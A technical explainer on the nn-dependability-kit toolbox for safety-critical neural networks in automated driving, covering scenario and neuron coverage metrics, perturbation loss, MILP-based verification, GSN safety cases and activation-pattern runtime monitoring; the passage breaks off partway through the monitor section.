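# nn-dependability-kit: the fortiss toolbox for safety-critical neural networks in automated driving

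## What the toolbox is and the safety argument it serves

nn-dependability-kit (NNDK for short) is an open-source toolbox for engineers who put neural networks into cars and have to show that the result is acceptably safe. Chih-Hong Cheng, Chung-Hao Huang and Georg Nührenberg developed it at fortiss, the Bavarian state research institute in Munich, and published it in November 2018. With it an engineer can measure how well data and tests cover the conditions a car will meet, try to prove that a network never produces certain bad outputs, and run a monitor that warns when a decision has no precedent in the training data.

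A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A very common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero: output = max(0, w·x + b). A neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if its output is zero. Neurons sit in layers, each of which feeds the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that part of an image shows a pedestrian. Instead of people setting the weights by hand, training adjusts them gradually until the network gives mostly right answers on a large collection of labelled examples.

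This fixes the function's behavior at the examples but constrains it only fairly loosely elsewhere. The processor can therefore work perfectly and the code can be free of bugs, yet the car can still miss a pedestrian. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) trace such failures to the data-driven process itself. A network that classifies its training examples correctly may behave unexpectedly on inputs that fall between them. The examples can also leave out entire driving conditions. The paper gives the admittedly artificial example of a team that collects data only in sunshine for a car that must also drive in snow.

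A neural network's errors matter more as the degree of automation rises. At level 3 of an industry scale that ends at 5, the car drives itself under limited conditions, such as on a motorway. The person at the wheel may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals, so until then no human is checking the network's output. The toolbox's main industrial example is a level-3 component for motorway manoeuvres that Audi developed.

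### Why established practice fits badly

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for the functional safety of electronics and software. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) states that, under this standard, a safety-relevant component must demonstrably satisfy its safety goals, whether or not it contains a neural network. The difficult part is demonstrating this. For conventional software, engineers write tests and then measure how much of the program the tests exercise. One strict measure, used in the aviation software standard DO-178C, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

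A network has hardly any decisions of that sort. If its neurons use a smooth rule instead of ReLU, the program is all arithmetic without a single "if", so any image runs the whole program and full coverage is meaningless. With ReLU, an engineer can treat each neuron as a decision between on and off, but the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A layer of 256 neurons has 2<sup>256</sup> on-off patterns, a number with 78 digits, and a typical network may have millions of neurons. Cheng and colleagues reject MC/DC for this reason. They also reject a simpler substitute, the percentage of neurons that a test set switches on, because a single neuron usually has little effect on the network's final answer.

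The mismatch goes beyond test coverage. In *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, Rabe, Milz and Mäder (2021) contrast the rigorous processes for traditional automotive software with the substantially different way teams develop and train machine learning models.

ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*), in December 2024, six years after the toolbox. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers cases where a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, known as functional insufficiencies. The network trained only in sunshine falls under ISO 21448. ISO set no general bar for safety because it judged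 that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Instead, it asks each project to build its own assurance argument and offers an example structure in an annex. fortiss had chosen much the same form in 2018.

The 2024 specification is already due for replacement. ISO moved it to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026, after abandoning a plan for a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard as new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* covers general requirements that apply to any AI technology. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a technical report in preparation, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, with a start date of June 2026. The report covers the same subject as the toolbox,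 and the standards committees' work on it is still at an early stage eight years later.

### Origins, licence and contents

The toolbox collects the results of several earlier papers. The fortiss publication list starts with a 2017 conference paper on the "maximum resilience" of networks, followed by the work on dependability metrics in 2018 and runtime monitoring in March 2019. Hirotoshi Yasuoka of DENSO, the Japanese car-parts maker, co-wrote the papers on coverage, metrics and monitoring. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg posted the first description of the toolbox in November 2018 and presented a revised version as an invited paper at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD) in November 2019.

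As of June 2019, funding came from a DENSO project called *Dependable AI for automotive systems*, an Audi project called *Audi Verifiable AI*, and a grant from the Chinese Academy of Science. Audi therefore paid for part of the work behind the toolbox's most prominent success story, which may still be accurate but is not an independent test.

The public code of *nn-dependability-kit* is licensed under version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone may use and change it, but anyone who distributes a changed version, or lets others use one over a network, must offer those users the source code on the same terms. Carmakers tend to keep their software closed, and the Audi project used a separate proprietary version.

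The developers list five packages, although they introduce them as four. The package `basic` reads a trained network and converts it into a form that the verification code can handle. `metrics` computes the dependability measures, and `atg` (automatic test generation) generates new test cases that would improve them. `formal` does the proofs, and `rv` does the runtime monitoring. The examples are notebooks that a user can run step by step. They cover traffic signs, handwritten digits and scenes from the A9 motorway near Munich, among other material.

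### The published argument

The outputs of these packages are meant as evidence in a safety case, and none of the packages shows by itself that a car is safe. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a safety case as a comprehensive, defensible and valid justification of a system's safety for a given application in a defined operating environment. Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram has a goal at the top, which is a claim. A strategy splits the goal into subgoals, which split further, and at the bottom are "solutions", GSN's term for items of evidence such as test results. Assumptions and context appear at the side.

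*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) uses the software of a heating system as a small example. It argues separately about the control function and the monitoring function, with a subgoal for each. A further subgoal claims that the two functions are independent. If they were not, a single fault could disable both, and the separate arguments together would not support the overall goal.

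Cheng and colleagues use a simplified GSN diagram to show where their tools fit. Its top goal, G1, is that the neural network functions correctly. Two assumptions, A1 and A2, rule out software and hardware faults. The strategy, S1, is to ensure correctness in each phase of the product's life, and this yields four subgoals.

Data preparation (G2) requires correct labels (G6) and data that cover all operating scenarios (G7). A scenario is one combination of conditions, such as rain, night and a wet road. For G7, the toolbox provides a coverage score and a generator that suggests which scenario to collect next (Sn1 and Sn2). The paper's description of the diagram includes no evidence for G6. G7 also depends on correct labels, because the coverage score is calculated from labels for conditions such as weather and road surface, so a dry road labelled as wet counts towards wet-road coverage.

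Training and validation (G3) splits into the network's rate of correct answers (G8), which engineers should also examine under different operating conditions (G9), and an understanding of how the network reaches its decisions (G10). If the network detects objects in images (assumption A5), the toolbox offers two measures here. Interpretation precision (Sn5) indicates whether the network recognises a pedestrian from the pedestrian's pixels or from the surroundings, and occlusion sensitivity (Sn6) shows how much of the object is vulnerable to being covered by a small patch.

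Testing and generalization (G4) covers ordinary performance figures (Sn7), a measure of how much the network's confidence drops under known disturbances such as haze or random noise (Sn8, for goal G11), and formal verification (Sn9). Formal verification supports the claim that the network satisfies a specification (G12). This assumes that someone can formally specify the relevant driving knowledge (A3).

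Unlike the other subgoals, the last one, operation (G5), must be met without labels, because there are none on the road, so the car cannot check whether the network's answers are right. The strategy (S3) is to raise a warning whenever a decision lacks support from similar cases in training. The toolbox's runtime monitor (Sn10) does this by comparing the current pattern of on and off neurons with the patterns it recorded from the training data.

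### How well the argument holds

The diagram maps the toolbox well, but its argument has a problem in the top goal, G1, because "functions correctly" allows no exceptions and most of the evidence comes as proportions. A network could have trained on every pair of driving conditions, score 99 percent in testing, keep its confidence in haze, and still miss a child in dark clothes. G1 would then be false even though all the evidence was in order. The paper's account also lacks a claim that the four phases together are enough, comparable to the heating system's extra subgoal. Formal verification partly avoids the problem of exceptions, since a proof covers every input within stated bounds. But the property to be proved must be stated mathematically, which isn't possible for "this is a pedestrian".

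The assumptions of fault-free hardware and software are easier to defend. ISO 26262 already deals with such faults, and it is reasonable for a paper about data to leave them there. Still, the software that has to work includes the toolbox. The developers of *nn-dependability-kit* warn that the solver it uses by default for proofs may crash on some problems and that the backup solver may crash too, and they strongly advise industrial users to use a commercial one, IBM's CPLEX. A crash is at least visible. A wrong "proved" would not be, and nothing in the diagram covers that case. (The 2024 ISO specification devotes a whole clause to confidence in development frameworks and tools.)

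The lack of a pass mark is probably more serious in practice. Cheng and colleagues show how to compute a coverage score and a loss of confidence, but they don't say what value meets a goal. Even a perfect score may not satisfy the goal it supports. G7 requires data on all operating scenarios, while the score in the paper's example checks only pairs of conditions, so a data set can contain rainy nights, rainy bends and bends at night without one rainy bend at night. The paper describes the coverage as complete only in a relative sense. In the metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues name a complete and validated set of metrics as their ultimate goal, which implies that they did not have one in 2018. ISO treats threshold design as a separate topic under the derivation of safety requirements.

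The fortiss diagram starts at the component, with nothing above G1 to link it to a vehicle-level safety case. That kind of case starts from hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian or braking hard for no reason in fast traffic, and works down to what each component must do. Leaving hazard analysis to the vehicle level is normal, and ISO does the same, but without a link to that analysis the diagram cannot show which network errors endanger anyone. The closest substitute is a table in the metrics paper, which grades mistakes by severity in plus signs: four for taking a pedestrian for background, three for taking a vehicle for background, two for taking a pedestrian for a vehicle, and one for each remaining confusion. The rankings are sensible, and engineers can turn them into weights, but they don't account for speed, distance or how long a mistake lasts. Missing a pedestrian for two seconds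 at 15 metres is more dangerous than missing one for a single video frame at 80 metres.

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg anticipated much of this in a footnote, writing that the diagram may not be complete but can serve as a basis for extensions. That is a fair reply for a tool paper, but it leaves the hard part to whoever extends the diagram. A fortiss follow-up, *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020), reuses the diagram but describes the toolbox more modestly, as "an ad-hoc solution limited to certain dependability aspects" of development.

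Others have since worked on these gaps. *The missing link* (2021) concerns safety cases for perception components, the parts of an automated car that work out what is around it, and starts from the claim that the whole driving system is acceptably safe. It reviews earlier work, including a pattern that pairs every claim about a machine-learning component with a separate confidence argument, showing why the test data, the trained model and the requirements support the claim. Such an argument would have to justify a pass mark. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) addresses the soundness of the reasoning itself, and draws on research that uses belief functions, which are related to probability theory, to estimate how much confidence a safety argument deserves.

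This literature still refers to the toolbox; *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the ICCAD paper. The networks have changed a good deal since that paper was published. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) is about vision-language-action models, which connect camera images and language directly to driving actions. Even the list of operating conditions behind G7 would be much harder to write for such a model.

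## Measuring the coverage of data and the robustness of the network

The `metrics` package measures four attributes, which Cheng and colleagues abbreviate to RICC. Robustness means the network copes with distorted or deliberately manipulated inputs. Interpretability means engineers understand important aspects of what it has learned. Completeness means the training data covers all important scenarios, and correctness means the network does its task without errors.

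### Scenario coverage on the A9

The toolbox paper works through an example with photographs of one place on the A9 motorway near Munich. Cheng and colleagues describe each photograph by five conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | cloudy, rainy, sunny |
| Time | day, night |
| Car's lane | inner, outer |
| Course of the road | straight, left bend, right bend |
| Surface | dry, wet |

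That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. Six photographs, each from a different scenario, cover 6/72 of them, or 8.3%. A team could collect the other 66, but Cheng and colleagues say that the number of conditions can easily reach 40. Even with only two values each, 40 conditions produce 2<sup>40</sup> scenarios, more than a trillion.

k-projection coverage is a weaker requirement. The engineer chooses a small number k, and the data must then contain every combination of values for every choice of k conditions. For k = 2:

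coverage = pairs of values that occur in the data ÷ pairs of values that could occur

Weather and time have 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, weather and course have 3 × 3 = 9, and the total over all ten choices of two conditions is 57. Each photograph shows ten pairs, so a few photographs can cover many of them. The six A9 photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs, or 56%, and nine well-chosen ones could cover them all. The same six photographs score 8.3% or 56% depending on the definition, so readers need to know k to interpret a coverage figure.

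The saving grows with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives an example with 20 conditions that take three values each. There are 3<sup>20</sup> scenarios, about 3.5 billion, but only 1,710 pairs (190 choices of two conditions, times nine combinations of values). For k = 3 the paper gives 10,260 triples, which appears to be a mistake. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations of values for each, so the figure should be 30,780. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because for a fixed k the number of combinations grows as a power of the number of conditions, while the number of scenarios grows exponentially.

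In the original definition, experts can also give each value a weight, and the number of images required for a pair of values is the product of their weights. If rain and night both have weight 3, the data needs nine images of rainy nights, and a tenth adds nothing to the score. If all weights are 1, one image per pair is enough.

### How the solver picks the next image

When pairs are missing, the toolbox searches for the one scenario that covers the most missing pairs. It expresses the search as a 0-1 integer program, which maximises a sum under linear constraints on variables that can only be 0 or 1.

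Each value of each condition gets a variable, 12 in the A9 example, which is 1 if the new image has that value. The variables for each condition must add up to 1, so that the image has exactly one kind of weather, one time of day and so on. Each missing pair also gets a variable, here 25 more. If the pair consists of values a and b and its own variable is p, the constraint is

0 ≤ a + b − 2p ≤ 1

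If the image has both values, a + b is 2, and p must be 1 to bring the total down to the permitted range. If the image lacks either value, a + b is at most 1, and p must be 0 to keep the total from going negative. The sum of all the p's is therefore the number of gaps that the image would fill, and the solver maximises it. For the A9 data, the solution is an image of a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, with the car in the inner lane. Seven of the image's ten pairs are new, so adding it would raise coverage to 39/57, or 68%.

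The solver could also propose a scene that is both sunny and at night, which the constraint sunny + night ≤ 1 rules out. The denominator must also exclude impossible pairs, or no data set could reach 100% coverage. Cheng and colleagues therefore count only combinations that the constraints permit, which would leave 56 pairs in the A9 example.

The same paper includes a trial with Carla, an open-source driving simulator. Cheng and colleagues started with five images described by six conditions, and the program proposed six more until the eleven covered every feasible pair. A constraint ruled out placing a car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Because the program picks one image at a time, the final set may be larger than necessary. The trial tracked only the coverage score, so it doesn't show whether a detector trained on the extra images would make fewer mistakes.

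### What full pair coverage leaves out

As with the rainy bend at night, full pair coverage can miss a combination of three conditions. Four images are enough for this to happen:

| Image | Surface | Time | Pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | night | no |
| 2 | wet | day | yes |
| 3 | dry | night | yes |
| 4 | dry | day | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four possible combinations, so pair coverage is 100%. Yet no image shows a pedestrian on a wet road at night, when headlights glare off the surface and people are hard to see. Raising k to 3 would close this gap, but combinations of four could still be missing.

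It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. For ordinary software, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, cite analyses of fault reports in which testing pairs of values would have exposed over 70% of faults, triples about 90%, and combinations of six nearly all. In their own experiments, on 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects, coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how well a suite detects faults.

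These percentages probably don't carry over to a driving network. A program that crashes with one browser on one operating system will usually crash every time the two are combined, so a single test finds the fault. One image per pair shows much less about a network, which may detect the pedestrian in one wet-road picture and miss the one in the next, because the result also depends on clothing, posture, distance and many other factors that nobody listed.

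Researchers still use pairwise coverage for driving tests. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines coverage of single values with coverage of pairs for simulated driving, on the grounds that failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) limits pairs or triples to the factors that influence the function under test, and adds tests at the boundaries of numerical ranges. Limiting the factors seems a sensible way to keep the number of tests manageable while covering triples where they are most likely to matter.

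The list is a bigger worry, since a condition that the experts forgot cannot lower the score. Cheng worked on this problem after moving to DENSO. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) treat each scenario as a belief that the network will behave alike on all images in it, which experts hold until a counterexample turns up. Their example is a white truck in heavy snow, which a detector may miss although it finds other vehicles ahead. The engineers must then either repair the network or refine the list, by adding a condition for snow or by separating white vehicles from the rest. When coverage is measured over pairs, refinement adds fairly few gaps. Splitting "dry" into two kinds of dry road in the A9 list, for example, would add at most ten. But engineers need a counterexample before they can refine the list, and a counterexample found on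 the road may be an accident.

ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives engineers a standard vocabulary of operating conditions, but someone still has to label every image with them. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do this without special training. Their 2,320 pictures illustrate 232 conditions, partly from the ISO list. The best model named the intended condition in 73% of cases, and on weather alone no model exceeded 77%. Ünal and colleagues consider the models too unreliable to use on their own in a car but good enough for offline work under human supervision, which would include labelling a data set. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

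Pair coverage also ignores how often anything occurs. A data set with one night image in a hundred can score 100%. For aviation, the European regulator EASA wants data to be both complete and representative, meaning that it follows the distribution of conditions in real operation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, treat pair coverage as evidence of completeness only. They measure representativeness separately, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

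D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of the data that condition x should have, Q(x) is the share it does have, and D is zero if the two distributions match. If 30% of driving happens at night but only 1% of the images show night, D is about 0.78 with natural logarithms. Stefani and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a value of 0.5 or more casts doubt on a claim that the data is representative. Users can require more night images through the toolbox's weights, but these set minimum numbers, not proportions.

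Cheng and colleagues also mention using the coverage score to discount other performance figures. An accuracy of 99% on the six A9 scenarios would shrink to 99% × 32/57, or 56%. The discount is a useful reminder that data is missing, but the discounted figure doesn't estimate accuracy on the road, because nobody knows how the network performs on the missing pairs.

### Coverage inside the network

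Neuron k-activation coverage does away with the experts' list. Cheng and colleagues reason that a neuron near the output switches on when the network has detected some high-level feature, so that combinations of on and off neurons also form scenarios. The engineer picks a layer with c neurons and a small k, and computes

coverage = on-off combinations of k neurons that occur in the data ÷ (C(c,k) · 2<sup>k</sup>)

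where C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons from c. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs with four on-off combinations each, so the denominator for k = 2 is 130,560. The calculation needs no labels at all. With k = 1 it becomes ordinary neuron coverage for a single layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a close relative named DeepCT, which also applies combinatorial testing to the neurons within a layer.

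One drawback is that impossible combinations of neuron activations are much harder to recognise than an impossible scenario such as a sunny night. For example, there may be no real image that activates neurons 17 and 203 together. In that case, the score cannot reach 100%, and nobody knows the true maximum.

The developers had doubts about this family of measures. In the k-projection paper, also from 2018, Cheng and colleagues write that criteria based on a network's internal structure are less likely to bring direct benefits, because engineers cannot choose what a neuron represents and can only work it out afterwards.

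Experiments have mostly confirmed the doubts, at least for simple neuron coverage. For *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles, and deliberately increased coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similarly weak relationship for robustness.

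The defects in the 2020 study were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool the network. A car mostly encounters ordinary scenes, but the results for natural inputs are no better. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which the number of misclassified natural inputs in a test set did not correlate with the set's coverage.

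*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of language models, helps explain why. Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added altered texts that made it fail. As a control, which much of the earlier work lacked, they instead added similarly altered texts that the model still classified correctly. Coverage usually rose in both cases, and the texts that caused failures added only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. Coverage seems to rise with new kinds of input, whether or not the model gets them wrong. It did track the diversity of a test set in most configurations, so Ren and colleagues accept it as a check on simple diversity, but they call it "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors.

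Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by such tests alone. As in ordinary software, a suite made up entirely of odd cases may expose many faults and still cover little. They require that a coverage measure never fall when someone adds a test, not depend on the order of the tests, and have a known maximum, so that engineers can tell when to stop. NLC, a prominent measure from 2023, fails all three requirements, and shuffling the test images alone lowered its value by up to 10.42%. k-activation coverage meets the first two because it only records which combinations have occurred. It has a theoretical maximum, but real images may not be able to reach it. Neither Harel-Canada and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested on-off pairs, so the toolbox's version may do better than the measures they examined,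 but there is little reason to assume so.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a simpler objection, which may be more damaging and needs no experiment: high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. A network trained only on sunny pictures may have no neurons that respond specifically to snow. A test set of sunny pictures could then achieve very high neuron coverage, and the coverage table would not show that snow was missing. Scenario coverage would show this, provided that snow is one of the listed conditions.

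### Perturbation loss

Perturbation loss is the toolbox's measure of robustness. The engineer chooses a set of alterations, such as rotation, noise or simulated snow, and limits their strength. For each test image the computer applies every alteration, records the network's confidence in the correct class, and keeps the worst result. The metric is the average drop over all images:

loss = average over images of (lowest confidence after alteration − original confidence)

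The formula gives a negative number when confidence falls. In one example from the metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues alter a picture of a car in three ways. The largest drop comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the network's gradients to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the error. It lowers the probability for "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, so this image contributes −0.22.

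In a second example, Cheng and colleagues test a network trained on German traffic signs by altering a picture of the sign for the end of a no-overtaking zone in seven ways. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, cuts the network's confidence from 100% to 16.6% and changes its classification. Over the whole data set, haze and fog do almost no harm even in the worst case, but FGSM and snow do enough harm that Cheng and colleagues recommend improvements.

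A large loss is solid evidence of a weakness, which the engineers can then work on. A small loss is much weaker evidence of robustness, because it covers only the listed alterations at the chosen strength. Simulated snow also differs from a real snowy road, where snow hides the lane markings and covers the tops of other cars. If the engineers add altered images to the training data, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, the loss should shrink for those alterations, so the next test should include some new ones.

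The average can also hide a large drop in confidence on a single image. If nine images lose nothing and one loses 0.8, the average drop is only 0.08, so it helps that the toolbox can report the maximum too. A drop in confidence does not necessarily mean an error. The network still classifies the car in the example as a car at 0.69, while a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 could be enough to change a classification.

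### Where the network looks

The last two metrics concern which parts of an image the answer depends on. The computer covers one small patch of the image, runs the network, notes the probability of the correct class, and repeats this with the patch in every position. The results form a heatmap with one pixel per patch position. A pixel is "hot" if covering that spot pushes the probability below a threshold that the engineer has set. The engineer also needs an outline of the object, drawn pixel by pixel, to tell which patch positions overlap it. Then:

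interpretation precision = hot pixels on the object ÷ all hot pixels

occlusion sensitivity = hot pixels on the object ÷ all pixels on the object

In Cheng and colleagues' example, the heatmap of a pedestrian has nine hot pixels. Five are on the person, all at the head, and the person takes up 30 pixels. Interpretation precision, which should be high, is therefore 5/9, or 56%, and occlusion sensitivity, which should be low, is 5/30, or 17%.

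The score of 5/9 means that covering something other than the pedestrian spoiled the detection in four places. If that happens with many pedestrians, the network may have learned where people usually stand as well as what they look like, and could miss someone in an unusual place. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing the object in other surroundings and adding such pictures to the training data. The score doesn't show whether the network uses the right features of the person, because a network that recognised pedestrians only by their shoes would score 100%.

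Given the 5/30 result, engineers can test whether the network still finds people whose heads are behind a signpost. The result is weak evidence about larger obstructions, because a parked car hides half a body at once and the patch hides only a little. Occlusion sensitivity and interpretation precision both depend on the patch size and the threshold, so engineers can compare two networks only if they keep these the same. With a low enough threshold, there may be no hot pixels. Occlusion sensitivity is then zero, the best possible score, and interpretation precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

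## Formal verification and runtime monitoring

Every metric so far depends on collected or altered images, and a network that does well on all of them can still fail on a new one. A formal proof also covers untested inputs, and a runtime monitor checks each of the network's decisions while the vehicle is driving.

### The front-car query

The toolbox's example comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One module draws boxes around the vehicles in the camera image, a second finds the edges of the car's own lane, and a small neural network selects the vehicle to follow. This network has ten slots for boxes. If the image shows eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the network must not choose either, because the car would then follow a vehicle that doesn't exist.

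Cheng and colleagues give the toolbox's `verify` function the network, a minimum and maximum for each input, the constraint that boxes 9 and 10 are empty, and the forbidden result (selecting box 9 or 10). The function checks whether any input that meets the bounds and the constraint produces the forbidden result. Any such input is a counterexample that engineers can examine. If there is none, the property holds for every arrangement of vehicles within the bounds. A proof would not show that the network picks the right vehicle, since a network that always chose box 1 would also pass.

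### Intervals and integer programming

The engine first uses interval propagation. From the lowest and highest value of each input, the computer works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, give these bounds for a neuron with weights w and inputs x:

lowest sum = Σ min(w · lowest x, w · highest x)

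highest sum = Σ max(w · lowest x, w · highest x)

ReLU then replaces negative bounds with zero. If two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the sum lies between −3 and 2 and the output between 0 and 2. If the forbidden result lies outside the intervals for the last layer, the proof is complete, because the intervals contain every value that can occur. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the intervals are an over-approximation and usually also contain values that can't occur.

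For an exact answer, the toolbox turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. ReLU consists of two linear pieces, and a variable b that is either 0 or 1 can switch between them. Let s be the neuron's sum, x its output, and M a constant at least as large as either can become in size. The constraints are:

x ≥ 0 and x ≥ s

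s ≤ b·M and s ≥ −(1 − b)·M

x ≤ s + (1 − b)·M and x ≤ b·M

If b is 1, s cannot be negative and x must equal s. If b is 0, s cannot be positive and x must be 0. The solver looks for values that satisfy these constraints for all neurons at once, together with the input constraints and the forbidden result.

In the worst case, the solver has to search every on-off combination of the neurons. The intervals reduce the work, because a neuron whose sum cannot change sign needs no switch. They also supply a small M, which helps because solvers usually start by allowing fractions for b. If s is −1, for example, the true output is 0. With M = 1, the constraints force x to 0 even when b is a fraction. With M = 100, setting b to 0.495 allows x to reach 49.5, and the solver has to spend time ruling such values out. With these and other refinements, Cheng and colleagues solved their problems about a hundred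 times faster than with a plain encoding.

The softmax function, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, contains exponentials that a linear program cannot express. But softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the solver can check whether box 9 has the highest probability by comparing the scores directly.

### Proofs about the last layers

A camera network with millions of neurons was far too large for this method, so the toolbox's developers advise users to analyse only the last few layers. Every image produces some values entering those layers, so if no such values lead to a forbidden output, no image can either. A proof of this kind is valid, but attempts at one often fail because it must also cover values that no image produces. Starting from the pixels doesn't solve this. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues,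 2019) notes that if each pixel may take any value, the counterexamples are pictures without texture, which experts reject because they look nothing like a road.

Cheng and colleagues take the bounds from the training data instead. They run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron at the cut. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof considers only that range, and a monitor in the car checks that the neuron's value stays within it for each new image.

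This is a form of assume-guarantee verification. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the usual version, in which engineers prove that one component has a property under an assumption, and then that the rest of the system makes the assumption true. The toolbox has no means of making the assumption true, only a monitor that reports when the assumption fails for an image. The proof doesn't apply to that image, so the car needs a fallback. If the assumption fails often, the proof is of little use.

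Separate ranges for each neuron are often too loose. Suppose neurons p and q both respond to bends in the road. In training, each takes values from 0 to 1, but they never differ by more than 0.1. The next layer computes a steering value of 2p − 2q, which must stay below 1. The separate ranges allow p = 1 and q = 0, which gives 2, so the proof fails. If the engineers also record that p − q stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the steering value cannot exceed 0.2 and the proof succeeds.

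These bounds are called an octagon because limits on p, q, p − q and p + q enclose a shape with up to eight sides. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues recorded differences only between adjacent neurons in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons therefore has 255 differences to check, rather than the 32,640 for all pairs, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them while the car is driving. Tighter bounds probably also cause more false alarms, because there are more limits that a harmless image could violate.

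### The Audi waypoint network

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the car's orientation there. The network runs as a standby for the main system. It should never steer far to the left when the road bends right, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels.

They therefore used human-labelled images to train a second, small network to recognise the bend from the neuron values at the cut. The solver then searches within the recorded bounds for values for which the small network detects a right bend but the main network steers far left.

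The proof leaves out any bend that the recogniser misses. If the recogniser reports a bend where there is none, the proof covers more cases than necessary, which does no harm. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and the recogniser misses it. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the neuron values stay within the recorded bounds and the main network behaves safely on every bend in the training data that the recogniser missed.

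This number is easy to misread because γ is a share of all images. If 10% of images show a right bend and the recogniser misses a fifth of those, γ is 2%. The guarantee is then 98%, although the proof covers only 80% of right bends. Engineers also have to estimate γ from labelled images, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. The paper reports no γ for the Audi network.

The data came from one section of the A9, in varying weather and lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved, conditionally, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in a right bend. That mistake seems more likely, and it would also take the car out of its lane. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, but the over-approximation may also be a cause, because the values that make the proof fail may not correspond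 to any real image.

For other properties, the method failed at an earlier stage. When Cheng and colleagues trained a recogniser for vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They suggest that a network trained to output only a waypoint discards unrelated information by its last layers. The method therefore works only for properties that can still be detected near the output. If vehicles in the next lane should affect the steering, the lack of information about them in those layers is a reason for concern.

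### The activation-pattern monitor

Unlike the value-range monitor, which supports a proof, the toolbox's activation-pattern monitor works without one. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes the method. After the network is trained, the training images are run through it again. For each class, the monitor stores the on-off patterns that correctly classified images produce in a layer near the output. If the network later classifies an image as a stop sign, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in the stop-sign set and warns if it isn't.

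An exact match is too strict a requirement, so the engineers enlarge each set. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, and the set takes in every pattern within a distance γ of a stored one. (This γ has nothing to do with the recogniser's error.)

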